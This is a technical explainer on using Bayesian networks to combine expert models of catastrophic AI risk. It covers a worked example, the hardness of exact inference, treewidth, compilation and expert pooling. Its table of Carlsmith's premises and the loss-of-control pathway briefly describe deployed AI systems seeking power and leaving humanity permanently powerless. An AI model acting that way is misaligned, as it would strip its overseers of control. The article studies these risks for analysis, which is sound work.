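# Approximate inference for combining expert-built models of catastrophic risk

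## Risk pathways as Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a mathematical model of several uncertain quantities and how they depend on one another. Risk analysts use such networks for catastrophes with little or no precedent, such as a loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). There are too few past cases to estimate the probability of these catastrophes directly, so analysts ask experts. An expert describes how the catastrophe could come about as a set of linked uncertain steps and assigns a probability to each step. This description is called a pathway model. Several pathway models expressed as Bayesian networks can share variables and be combined into one network, which an analyst can use to compute the probability of catastrophe. Exact computation can take impractically long on a large network, so analysts often use approximate inference, which is faster but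 loses some accuracy.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) splits risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard (the source of the risk) to a harm. Risk estimation then assigns a likelihood and a severity to the steps. In their account, a well-formed scenario includes the initiating hazard and the conditions it needs, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that might hold or fail, and the specific harm that results. These estimates mostly have to come from expert judgement, because new AI capabilities have no track record and nobody can run tests in conditions close enough to the real world.

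A pathway can also be purely qualitative. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps pathways for six risks, including cyber offence and both sudden and gradual loss of control. In outline, the pathway for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has an AI model with the relevant capabilities as the hazard, the release of an agent as the event, and mass injury and death as the consequence. Chin deliberately omits probabilities because the aim is to find points where a safeguard could interrupt the sequence.

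### A chain of conditional steps

Carlsmith (2021) assigns probabilities to a pathway in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. If all six of the report's premises hold, an existential catastrophe occurs by 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and base those plans on a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power would bring about.

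| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given all earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
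| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

Each of these numbers is the probability of a step given that every earlier step has happened, so their product is exactly the probability that all six happen, whether or not the steps are independent. Errors can enter when a person estimates the numbers. Carlsmith notes that it is hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have turned out true, so an estimator may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. For example, the 65% for trillion-dollar damage is conditional on safe systems having proved much harder to build and the incentives to build being strong, and Carlsmith thinks those conditions raise the figure a lot.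 An expert who answered for the world as it looks today would probably give a lower figure, which would make the final product too low even though the multiplication is correct.

He also worries that each extra premise tends to lower the total, because people are reluctant to assign very high probabilities. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He doubts this check is very informative, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The answer ranges from about 1% with low inputs for the six premises to about 40% with high ones, and this very wide range affects how precise the arithmetic needs to be.

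The product is also only a lower bound on the probability of this kind of catastrophe, because somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes that break one of the premises. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a more serious concern that breaking the risk into steps towards catastrophe, rather than steps towards a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, may bias everyone's estimates downwards. The review likens this to an objection by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, that the risk might divide more naturally with "or" than with "and". The choice matters because adding required steps can only lower the probability, while adding alternative routes can only raise it. Carlsmith replies in part that packing an argument into very few premises can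 hide steps that really are all required.

A chain cannot represent the "or", as a count of the missing probabilities shows. If each premise is a variable that may depend on all the earlier ones, the first premise needs one probability, the second needs two (one for each value of the first), the third needs four, and the sixth needs 32, for a total of 63. Carlsmith gives six, for the case where every earlier premise is true. These are enough to calculate the probability that all six premises hold, but not the probability of any path that continues past a false premise. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on turning arguments about AI risk into formal models, nonetheless treats his report as a natural candidate for a Bayesian network, and an earlier modelling project, MTAIR, had already built it into a software model.

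### The parts of a Bayesian network

Every calculation is based on the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of values of all the variables. With n yes-or-no variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations. By the chain rule, the probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given the values of all the variables before it in some fixed order. Carlsmith's multiplication is one use of this rule.

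The saving comes from conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who already knows the value of the third, learning one of them does not change the probability of the other. *Belief Networks*, a textbook section that uses an older name for the same thing, builds its definition on this. Put the variables in order. The parents of a variable are a smallest set of earlier variables that makes all the other earlier ones irrelevant to it. Draw an arrow from each parent to its child. No cycle can arise, because arrows only ever run from earlier variables to later ones. The chain rule then shrinks to the factorisation

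P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

where the symbol ∏ means the product over all the variables, and a variable without parents contributes its plain probability.

A variable's conditional probability table lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. With k yes-or-no parents, the table has 2ᵏ rows, so it is hard to fill in when a variable has many parents. *Belief Networks* warns that neither data nor experts may be able to supply all the numbers.

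A query is a probability that an analyst wants from the network. It may be conditional on evidence, which is the set of variables whose values the analyst observes or assumes. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, a short encyclopaedia entry from 1997, points out that the factorisation determines the answer to every such query. An analyst can therefore use the same network to predict effects from causes and to infer the likely causes of an effect.

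Missing arrows are claims about the world, and they can be wrong. *Belief Networks* has a house-wiring example in which lights fail independently of one another. If some of the lights come from the same batch, their failures may not be independent. The fix is to add a shared cause, in this case a variable for whether the batch is bad, with an arrow to each of its lights. One broken light then raises the probability that the batch is bad, and therefore that other lights from it are broken.

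### The example network

The following network has five yes-or-no variables and invented numbers, small enough for a reader to check every answer by hand.

| Variable | Meaning | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| R | There is an intense AI race | 0.3 |
| A | Humans lose control of an AI system | 0.10 if R, 0.01 if not |
| B | Somebody misuses AI catastrophically | 0.08 if R, 0.01 if not |
| F | The response fails | 0.5 if R, 0.2 if not |
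| C | Catastrophe | 1 if (A or B) and F, otherwise 0 |

Arrows run from R to A, B and F, and from A, B and F to C. There are two pathways, loss of control and misuse, and either can lead to catastrophe if the response fails as well. The race is their shared cause. Chin mentions one taxonomy of catastrophic AI risks that lists an AI race side by side with malicious use and rogue AI; here the race comes before the other two and makes both more likely. The factorisation is

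P(R, A, B, F, C) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(B | R) × P(F | R) × P(C | A, B, F).

An unrestricted joint distribution over five yes-or-no variables needs 31 numbers (32 combinations, less one because their probabilities sum to 1). This network needs seven from the experts, plus the rule for C. That count depends on the order of the variables. If an analyst put R after A, B and F, then B would need an arrow from A, F would need arrows from both, and R would need arrows from all three. The experts would then have to supply 15 numbers to describe the same distribution, most of them awkward, such as the probability of a failed response given misuse without loss of control.

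The forward query is P(C), the probability of catastrophe given no evidence. Six of the 32 combinations include a catastrophe and have a probability above zero, and F is "yes" in all six.

| R | A | B | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.92 × 0.5 | 0.013800 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.3 × 0.90 × 0.08 × 0.5 | 0.010800 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.08 × 0.5 | 0.001200 |
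| no | yes | no | 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 | 0.001386 |
| no | no | yes | 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.2 | 0.001386 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.2 | 0.000014 |

The six probabilities sum to 0.028586, so P(C) is 0.0286, a little under 3%.

Combining A and B first gives the same number in fewer steps. In a race, the probability that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.172. Catastrophe also requires a failed response, so its probability is 0.172 × 0.5 = 0.086. Without a race, the two probabilities are 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199 and 0.0199 × 0.2 = 0.00398. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.086 + 0.7 × 0.00398 = 0.0286. Catastrophe is more than twenty times as likely with a race as without one.

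The conditional query P(R | C) runs the other way: if a catastrophe occurs, how probable is it that there was a race? The three rows with a race sum to 0.0258, so

P(R | C) = 0.0258 / 0.028586 = 0.90.

The race starts at 30% and rises to 90% once C is evidence.

Other queries show how the two pathways depend on each other. The probability of misuse is 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.031, but it rises to 0.067 given that loss of control has happened. It rises because loss of control is evidence of a race (P(R | A) is 0.81), and a race makes misuse more likely. Neither causes the other in this network. Once the analyst knows whether there is a race, learning about A no longer changes the probability of B, so A and B are conditionally independent given R.

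Evidence about the catastrophe can have the opposite effect. Given C, the probability of A is 0.0164 / 0.028586 = 0.57. Given both C and B, it falls to 0.09, because misuse already accounts for the catastrophe. This effect is called explaining away. *Belief Networks* illustrates it with a fire alarm. A report that people are leaving a building raises the probability that somebody tampered with the alarm from 0.02 to 0.40. Also observing smoke lowers it to 0.03, because a fire is now the better explanation.

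Using such a network for policy also requires Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. To represent an action, the analyst deletes the arrows into the variable acted on and fixes its value. In the example, the probability of catastrophe after observing a loss of control is 0.44, partly because the observation is evidence of a race, which would weaken the response. If someone instead caused the loss of control deliberately, whether or not there was a race, the probability of a race would stay at 30%. The response would then fail with its ordinary probability of 0.29, so the probability of catastrophe would also be 0.29. This second calculation only makes sense if the arrows represent causes, which is a further judgement for the experts.

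### Three tasks that "aggregation" can mean

Aggregating risk models can mean reconciling experts who disagree about the same variables, joining models of different pathways, or computing answers from the combined model. Each of these tasks can introduce errors, and a reader cannot tell from the final number which task they came from.

Suppose a second expert disagrees with only one entry in the example, putting the probability of losing control in a race at 0.30 instead of 0.10. P(C) then rises from 0.0286 to 0.0562, about double. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each expert, or whether to average at all. A poor decision will affect the answer even if the computation is flawless.

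Joining pathways raises a different problem, even among experts who would agree on every number. Suppose one team models loss of control with the variables R, A and F, and another models misuse with R, B and F. Whoever joins the models must decide whether R, the race, is the same variable in both. Keeping two unlinked race variables would preserve each team's tables but cut the connection between the pathways. F, the failed response, raises the same question, since it might mean a failed shutdown to one team and a failed public-health campaign to the other. Under the clarity principle in *Belief Networks*, someone who knew everything about the world should be able to say what value a variable has. "An intense AI race" fails this test without a sharper definition, and Carlsmith concedes that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. Touzet and colleagues warn against adding up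 the failure probabilities of separate components, arguing that safety is a property of the whole system.

A joined model can also leave out a pathway that no team thought of. *Belief Networks* describes a partial remedy, which is to add a variable for whether the model is appropriate at all. If it is not, the network uses cruder probabilities, which someone still has to supply.

Exact inference computes a query with no error beyond rounding, and with five variables it can be done by hand. Pearl notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For large networks, he suggests an approximation such as random simulation when exact inference would take an unreasonable amount of computation. Approximation introduces its own error. An estimate of 0.020 for P(C), for example, would have an absolute error of only 0.0086 but a relative error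 of 30%.

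## Why exact inference becomes intractable

The most direct exact method multiplies out the probability of every combination of values, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that include a catastrophe. The example network has only 32 combinations, but a network of 30 yes-or-no variables has 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, and every further variable doubles the number. A computer that processes a billion combinations a second would need about a second for 30 variables, 13 days for 50 and 37 years for 60.

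Much of this work is repetition. Half of the 32 products in the example begin with the same 0.3 for the race, so we can factor it out and multiply by it once. Faster exact methods do this systematically, summing over some variables early so that later steps involve fewer numbers. How much work this saves depends on how the variables are connected. On some networks these methods replace a billion products with about a hundred, and on others they save almost nothing.

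### Variable elimination

Variable elimination removes variables one at a time until only the query variable remains. To remove a variable, the method multiplies all the tables that contain it into one larger table. It then sums that table over the variable's values and replaces the tables it multiplied with the smaller table that results.

The example starts with five tables: P(R), P(A | R), P(B | R), P(F | R) and the rule for C, which is a table over A, B, F and C. Suppose the analyst removes R, the race, first. Four of the five tables involve R, and their product has 16 entries, one for each combination of R, A, B and F. Adding each entry with a race to the matching entry without one leaves eight numbers, the joint distribution of A, B and F.

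| A (loss of control) | B (misuse) | F = yes (response fails) | F = no |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.001214 | 0.001256 |
| yes | no | 0.015186 | 0.019344 |
| no | yes | 0.012186 | 0.016344 |
| no | no | 0.261414 | 0.673056 |

For instance, the entry 0.015186 is the sum of 0.013800 from the case with a race and 0.001386 from the case without one. By the rule for C, a catastrophe happens in the top three rows of the F = yes column. To remove A, B and F, we therefore add 0.001214, 0.015186 and 0.012186, which gives P(C) = 0.028586, as before.

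The order in which the analyst removes variables affects the size of the tables. Removing A first means multiplying the two tables that contain it, P(A | R) and the rule for C. Together these tables involve all five variables, so their product has 32 entries, as many as the full joint distribution.

| Step | R first: variable removed | Entries in the product | A first: variable removed | Entries in the product |
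|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 16 (R, A, B, F) | A | 32 (R, A, B, F, C) |
| 2 | A | 16 (A, B, F, C) | B | 16 (R, B, F, C) |
| 3 | B | 8 (B, F, C) | F | 8 (R, F, C) |
| 4 | F | 4 (F, C) | R | 4 (R, C) |

Both orders give the same answer. The difference in size is only a factor of two here, but it can be far larger. Suppose a race has 29 possible consequences, none linked to any other, and the query is about one of them. Removing the race first puts all 30 variables into a single table of 1.07 billion entries, whereas removing the other 28 consequences first keeps every table to at most four entries.

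Finding the best order for removing variables is a hard problem. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (Gao, 2012) notes that the equivalent problem on graphs is NP-complete. Software therefore relies on rules of thumb, such as always removing the variable that currently produces the smallest table. These rules can miss the best order, which makes the calculation slower but never affects the accuracy of the answer.

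### Treewidth and junction trees

The treewidth of a network is one less than the number of variables in the largest table that variable elimination has to build under the best possible order. Subtracting one is a convention that gives tree-shaped graphs a treewidth of 1.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, use an equivalent definition of treewidth based on the graph alone. Linking every pair of variables that have a child in common, then dropping the directions of the arrows, gives the moralised graph, in which two variables are linked whenever they appear in the same table. The variables are then arranged in overlapping groups, and the groups are joined into a tree. Every linked pair must appear together in some group, and the groups containing any given variable must form a connected part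 of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement.

In the example, A, B and F are parents of C, so the moralised graph links them to one another. R and C are the only pair not linked. Since R, A, B and F are all linked to one another, any arrangement must put them together in some group, so the treewidth is at least 3. Removing R first gives a width of 3, so no order does better.

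If the variables are yes-or-no and the treewidth is w, the largest table has 2ʷ⁺¹ entries. Elimination builds at most one table per variable, so n variables need at most n × 2ʷ⁺¹ entries in total. Doubling the number of variables at a fixed treewidth doubles this limit, while adding ten to the treewidth multiplies it by 1,024.

Exact inference can take far more computation in one network of 30 yes-or-no variables than in another. If each variable depends only on the one before it, the network is a chain with treewidth 1, and eliminating variables from one end takes 29 tables of four entries each, or 116 entries in all. If every variable instead depends on all the earlier ones, the treewidth is 29 and at least one table must cover all 30 variables. However, nobody would build the second network from expert judgement, because the experts would have to supply 1,073,741,823 probabilities.

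High treewidth is harder to notice in a network that experts could easily fill in. In a 30-by-30 grid of yes-or-no variables with arrows running right and down, no variable has more than two parents, so fewer than 3,600 probabilities define the whole model. Yet the grid's treewidth is at least 30, so elimination has to build a table of at least 2.1 billion entries. Kwisthout and colleagues remark that network builders commonly turn the theory into a guideline to limit each variable's parents. The guideline is sensible, since a variable with k parents forces a table over k + 1 variables, but the grid shows that following it does not guarantee a low treewidth.

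Variable elimination answers one query at a time. An analyst who also wants the probability of a race given catastrophe, then of misuse given catastrophe, would repeat most of the work for each. A junction tree avoids this repetition by storing the groups of variables from a tree arrangement and passing results between neighbouring groups. The software first multiplies each of the network's tables into a group that contains all of that table's variables. It then passes summaries inward from the ends of the tree to one chosen group, and back out. Each summary is a table over the variables that two neighbouring groups share. After both passes, which together take about twice as much computation as a single query, every group holds the joint distribution of its variables given the evidence.

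The example needs only two groups, {R, A, B, F} and {A, B, F, C}, which share A, B and F. The first group sends the second a summary, the eight-number table above, which is enough to find P(C). If the analyst then enters a catastrophe as evidence, the second group sends back a summary with a 1 for each of the three combinations of A, B and F that allow a catastrophe and a 0 for the other five. Multiplying this summary into the first group's 16 entries and rescaling gives P(R | C) = 0.90, P(A | C) = 0.57 and P(B | C) = 0.47 in a single calculation. The junction tree avoids repeated work, but its largest group still has four variables, so treewidth still limits exact inference.

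### Proofs that no method is always fast

Complexity theorists have given strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm can avoid large tables on every network. They have proved that a fast general method for inference would also quickly solve problems for which nobody has found a fast method in decades of trying.

Gregory Cooper published the first such proof in 1990, as Kwisthout and colleagues recount. It uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Take the formula

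(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

The formula can be turned into a Bayesian network in which x, y and z are variables, each with a probability of 0.5 of being true. Each bracket is also a variable, with the variables inside it as parents and a table that contains only zeros and ones. A last variable, S, combines the brackets with "and". The formula is true in two of the eight equally likely assignments of x, y and z, one where only y is true and one where only y is false, so P(S) is 2/8, or 0.25.

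P(S) is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast method for computing P(S) in every such network would also decide satisfiability fast. Satisfiability is NP-complete even when each clause has only three variables, so exact inference is NP-hard. The only probabilities in the network are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the difficulty does not come from numbers that are hard to estimate.

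Inference requires more than deciding satisfiability. Multiplying P(S) by the number of assignments gives the number that make the formula true, here 0.25 × 8 = 2. Computing a probability is therefore at least as hard as counting solutions. The proof by Roth (1996), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, builds on this link and also covers approximate answers. #P, pronounced "sharp P", is the class of counting problems in which any proposed solution is quick to check. Inference also reduces to counting with weights on the solutions. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, describe both problems as #P-complete, meaning that they are as hard as any problem in the class.

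Roth proves that counting the variable assignments that make a formula true is intractable even for monotone formulas, which use "and" and "or" but never "not". Deciding whether a monotone formula can be true is trivial, because setting every variable to true always works. Many catastrophe models are monotone, including the example's rule for C, so an analyst cannot assume that a model with such simple logic will be easy to compute.

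Exact inference is still intractable in general when a decision-maker only wants to know whether the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. According to *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009), this yes-or-no version of inference is complete for a class called PP, which contains all of NP.

The 2010 paper by Kwisthout and colleagues, unlike the proofs above, shows that treewidth is the cause of the difficulty, but it relies on a stronger assumption called the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that for some constant c above 1, deciding satisfiability with three variables per bracket takes at least on the order of cⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems. The hypothesis also rules out methods that are slower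 than any polynomial but faster than exponential.

Their proof starts from constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing values for several variables so that certain pairs take only permitted combinations. Dániel Marx had shown in 2007 that, under the same hypothesis, the time needed to solve this problem must grow almost exponentially with treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues turn any such problem into a Bayesian network. Each variable takes each of its possible values with equal probability. Each constraint becomes a yes-or-no variable that has the two constrained variables as parents and is "yes" when their combination is permitted. A last variable is "yes" if every constraint holds. Their example has four constraints and four variables, each with three possible values. Three of the 81 combinations satisfy all the constraints, so the last variable has a 3/81 probability of being "yes",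 or about 0.037. If the constraints had no solution, that probability would be zero.

To join the constraints, the paper follows a tree arrangement of the network and gives each group in the tree its own small "and" variable, which combines the constraints in that group with the results from the groups below. This raises the treewidth by at most three. A single "and" variable with every constraint as a parent could raise it enormously. The new network would then be hard because of the translation, and the proof would establish nothing about the original treewidth. With the small variables, a fast method for networks of high treewidth would yield a fast method for constraint problems of high treewidth, which would contradict Marx's result.

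For a treewidth of w, the theorem rules out any method that accepts arbitrary networks and whose exponent grows more slowly than w / log w. Variable elimination and junction trees have exponents proportional to w, so they could be improved by at most a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Kwisthout and Bodlaender reached a similar bound the year before and concluded that the existing algorithms are "in some sense optimal".

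Kwisthout and colleagues' result applies to methods that accept arbitrary networks. It leaves open whether a method could be fast on some special class of high-treewidth networks, such as those with a particular pattern of arrows. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2008) rules out more of these exceptions for undirected models, which are close relatives of Bayesian networks whose links have no direction. It considers a family of graphs whose treewidth grows without limit. Assuming that graphs of high treewidth always contain fairly large grids, it shows how to embed any problem on a planar graph (one that can be drawn without crossing lines) in a member of the family. Inference on planar graphs is already NP-hard, so restricting the graphs to one such family does not make inference easy. The proof allows any numbers in the tables, however, so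 inference can still be easy on a high-treewidth network with particular numbers, such as many zeros.

### What the proofs imply for one risk model

These theorems describe how running time grows across an unlimited collection of networks. A risk model is a single network of fixed size, so an analyst cannot tell from the theorems alone how long inference on it will take. If the network has low treewidth, variable elimination will be fast whatever the probabilities are. High treewidth suggests that exact inference may be slow but does not prove it. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) adds that networks with very high treewidth are usually the most difficult for approximate methods too, so switching to approximation may not help.

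An analyst can check whether exact inference is feasible for a particular model before computing any probabilities. For a given elimination order, the table sizes depend only on the graph and on how many values each variable has, so software can try many orders and report the one with the smallest tables. At eight bytes per number, a table over 25 yes-or-no variables takes 0.27 gigabytes, one over 30 takes 8.6 gigabytes, and one over 40 takes 8.8 terabytes. If some order keeps every table to 25 such variables or fewer, a laptop can probably compute the exact answer. If the best order found needs a table over 40, the check is inconclusive, because a better order may exist and the tables may contain zeros that another method could exploit.

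The number of variables alone doesn't show whether exact inference is feasible, because the cost also depends on how connected the network is. *AMTAIR*, a thesis by Meyer (2025) on software that uses language models to turn written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks, gives thresholds based on the number of variables, though Meyer recognises that connectivity matters. Meyer expects exact inference to be interactive below 20 variables, to take seconds to minutes between 20 and 50, and to give way to approximate methods above 50. Elsewhere in the thesis, the limit is about 30 to 40 variables with "moderate connectivity", or 50 and more with "complex dependencies". These are expectations about the design, and the thesis doesn't support them with timings on networks of different sizes.

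Exact methods can easily handle the thesis's main case. Meyer's software turned Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI into a network of 23 variables and 29 links. If all 23 variables are yes-or-no, there are 8,388,608 combinations, and a computer can go through every one in seconds.

Counting the links suggests that variable elimination would need far fewer steps. Connecting 23 variables without loops takes 22 links, so this network has seven extra. The treewidth of a network without loops equals the largest number of parents that any variable has. Each extra link raises the treewidth by at most one, because adding that link's parent to every group of variables is enough to account for it. So if no variable has more than four parents, the treewidth is at most 4 + 7 = 11, and no table needs more than 4,096 entries. The true treewidth is probably lower, because some of the extra links may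 not raise it.

Exact inference can be just as easy on larger models. Suppose the example had 100 pathways instead of two, each more likely in a race, with catastrophe still requiring at least one of them together with a failed response. This network has 103 variables. The catastrophe variable has 101 parents, so its table has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows, too many to store. We can avoid this table by working out the "or" in stages. One new variable records whether either of the first two pathways has happened, the next whether that variable or the third pathway is "yes", and so on. This adds 99 variables, for a total of 202, without changing the probability of catastrophe. Each stage involves only four variables, and the whole calculation fits in 100 tables of 16 entries. The network has four times as many variables as Meyer's threshold allows, but exact inference on it takes a small fraction of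 a second. A rule based only on the number of variables would not predict this, since adding variables is what made the network tractable.

The number of variables can also understate the difficulty of inference. Ten variables with ten possible values each have 10 billion combinations, while 30 yes-or-no variables have about 1 billion. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) studies how hard inference is when the number of variables is the measure of difficulty. Its results suggest that keeping this number small does not guarantee fast inference if the variables may take many values. In a risk model, dividing "AI capability" into ten levels enlarges every table that includes it.

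A better short rule, from teaching slides for the Bayesian network package bnlearn, is that exact methods scale badly when a network has many nodes and many arcs. But even a fairly small number of links can be too many if they fall in the wrong places. Gao analysed random two-layer networks in which each lower-layer variable has a fixed number of parents, chosen at random from the upper layer. With two parents each, the treewidth of a large network almost certainly stays at three or less if the lower layer has under half as many variables as the upper. Once the lower layer is more than about 1.18 times as large as the upper, the treewidth almost certainly grows in proportion to the number of upper-layer variables. The network is still sparse at that point, with just over two links for every upper-layer variable. Gao also cites a real two-layer network, the medical database QMR-DT, which links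 about 600 diseases to about 4,000 symptoms. Exact inference on it is generally intractable, even though every link runs directly from a disease to a symptom.

Exact inference is probably easier on expert-built models than on random networks, because experts mostly link variables that share a subject, as when someone modelling misuse connects misuse variables to each other. Exact methods can then eliminate the variables one cluster at a time, though joining several teams' models adds links between the clusters. Gao concludes that the random networks are inadequate for evaluating exact methods because their treewidth is so high. The size of the largest table, which software can estimate in advance, is a more reliable guide to whether exact inference is feasible than the number of variables or links.

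### Pruning and compilation

Some networks with large tables can still be solved exactly, because the query depends on only part of the network or because the tables have a simple logical structure.

*Pruning Bayesian Networks for Efficient Computation* (Baker and Boult, 2013) describes two kinds of variables that an analyst can delete without changing the answer to a query. The first are conditionally independent of the query given the evidence. The second, called barren variables, have no children, no evidence and no part in the query. Deleting a barren variable may make one of its parents barren, and that parent can then be deleted too. Finding all the deletable variables takes time proportional to the number of links in the network, which is negligible compared with the time inference takes.

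Barren variables drop out because each row of a probability table sums to one. When we compute the probability of losing control in the example with no evidence, C is barren, and summing over its two values multiplies everything by 1. With C gone, B and F are barren too. Only R and A remain, and P(A) = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037. A method that removed only independent variables would have kept B and F, since both are correlated with A through the race. Baker and Boult give a more extreme case, a query about a variable without parents when there is no evidence. Removing only independent variables might leave the whole network, but pruning barren variables leaves just the queried variable, whose probability the expert has already stated.

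Pruning helps least with the most important query, the probability of catastrophe. In a risk model, catastrophe usually comes at the end of all the arrows, so every variable that feeds into it has to stay. In the example, P(C) needs all five variables. Pruning is more useful for intermediate queries and for models with many side branches, such as warning signs that nobody has observed yet. Once somebody observes a warning sign, it is no longer barren and has to be restored to the model. Baker and Boult acknowledge that rerunning the procedure for each new piece of evidence adds computation.

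Analysts sometimes also use the word "pruning" for removing parts of a network in ways that can change the answer. Meyer suggests that an analyst asking about deployment risk might temporarily ignore technical details about interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. If those details influence deployment in the network, they are ancestors of the query, and ignoring them is an approximation. Baker and Boult's criterion distinguishes this from exact pruning. They also prove that the graph alone cannot justify any further exact pruning, although particular numbers in the tables might.

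Compilation uses those numbers, especially the zeros and ones in logical rules. The table for "A or B" has a row for every combination of A and B, but once A is "yes" the value of B no longer matters. Compilation software first expresses the network as a logical formula, then rewrites it so that every "or" joins cases that cannot happen together and every "and" joins parts that share no variables. The software can then replace each "or" with an addition and each "and" with a multiplication. The result is an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of these operations that computes the probability.

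For the example, "A or B" becomes two exclusive cases: A happens, or A does not happen and B does. The circuit for P(C) is

0.3 × 0.5 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.08) + 0.7 × 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.0258 + 0.002786 = 0.028586.

This takes six multiplications and three additions, whereas the first calculation of P(C), which listed six combinations, took 18 multiplications and five additions. Each further pathway adds two multiplications and two additions, one of each for the case with a race and one of each for the case without. With 100 pathways, the circuit has 202 multiplications and 199 additions, while the single table for catastrophe would have 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows.

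A circuit can stay small even when the treewidth is high if the logic rules out enough combinations, but a small circuit is not guaranteed. If compilation always produced one quickly, we could use it to count the solutions of any formula quickly, which Roth's result makes very unlikely. On some networks, the software runs out of memory before it finishes compiling the circuit.

If compilation succeeds, the analyst only has to do it once. The circuit's shape depends only on the logic, so the same circuit works with new probabilities, although changing a zero entry to a nonzero one may require a new circuit. For the second expert from earlier, replacing 0.10 with 0.30 and 0.90 with 0.70 changes the first part of the sum to 0.3 × 0.5 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.08) = 0.0534, and the total is 0.0562, as before. A panel of 50 experts who agreed on the structure but disagreed on the numbers would need one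 compilation and 50 such evaluations.

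## Combining experts who disagree about the same pathway

Fifty experts who agree on a network's structure but not on its numbers will give fifty probabilities of catastrophe, while a decision-maker usually wants one. A pooling rule turns several probability distributions into one. The combined probability can depend heavily on which rule the analyst uses and at what stage they apply it. In one simple case below, averaging the experts' final answers gives a probability eight times as high as averaging their numbers for each step.

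### The linear and logarithmic pools

Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, a paper from 1999, describe two rules as the most common and best studied. Both start from the probability that each expert gives to every complete combination x of values, such as a race with loss of control, no misuse, a failed response and a catastrophe. Each expert i has a weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to one. The linear pool is the weighted average

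P(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(x)

where the symbol Σ means the sum over all the experts. The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean

P(x) = (1/Z) ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(x)^wᵢ

where dividing by Z makes the pooled probabilities sum to one. For a single yes-or-no variable and equal weights, the logarithmic pool is the same as the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are odds of 4 and 1/4, whose geometric mean is 1, so the pooled probability is 0.5.

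The two experts in the example network differ only on the probability of losing control in a race (0.10 and 0.30), so their probabilities of catastrophe are 0.0286 and 0.0562. With equal weights, the linear pool gives P(C) = 0.0424, halfway between the two.

The logarithmic pool gives 0.0387, but it also lowers the probability of a race from 0.300 to 0.293, even though both experts put it at 0.3. In a race, the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities is √(0.10 × 0.30) = 0.173 for losing control and √(0.90 × 0.70) = 0.794 for keeping it, which sum to only 0.967. Without a race the experts agree, so the corresponding sum is 1. Rescaling the whole distribution therefore leaves a race with less probability than either expert gave it. The logarithmic pool shifts probability away from situations in which the experts disagree about what happens next.

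One advantage of the linear pool is that the pooled probability of any event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, a property Dietrich and List call event-wise independence. The logarithmic pool has a different advantage: the analyst can condition on evidence before or after pooling and get the same distribution. As Pennock and Wellman recount, Christian Genest proved in 1984 that no pooling rule can have both properties if it also respects unanimous agreement and doesn't just adopt one expert's view.

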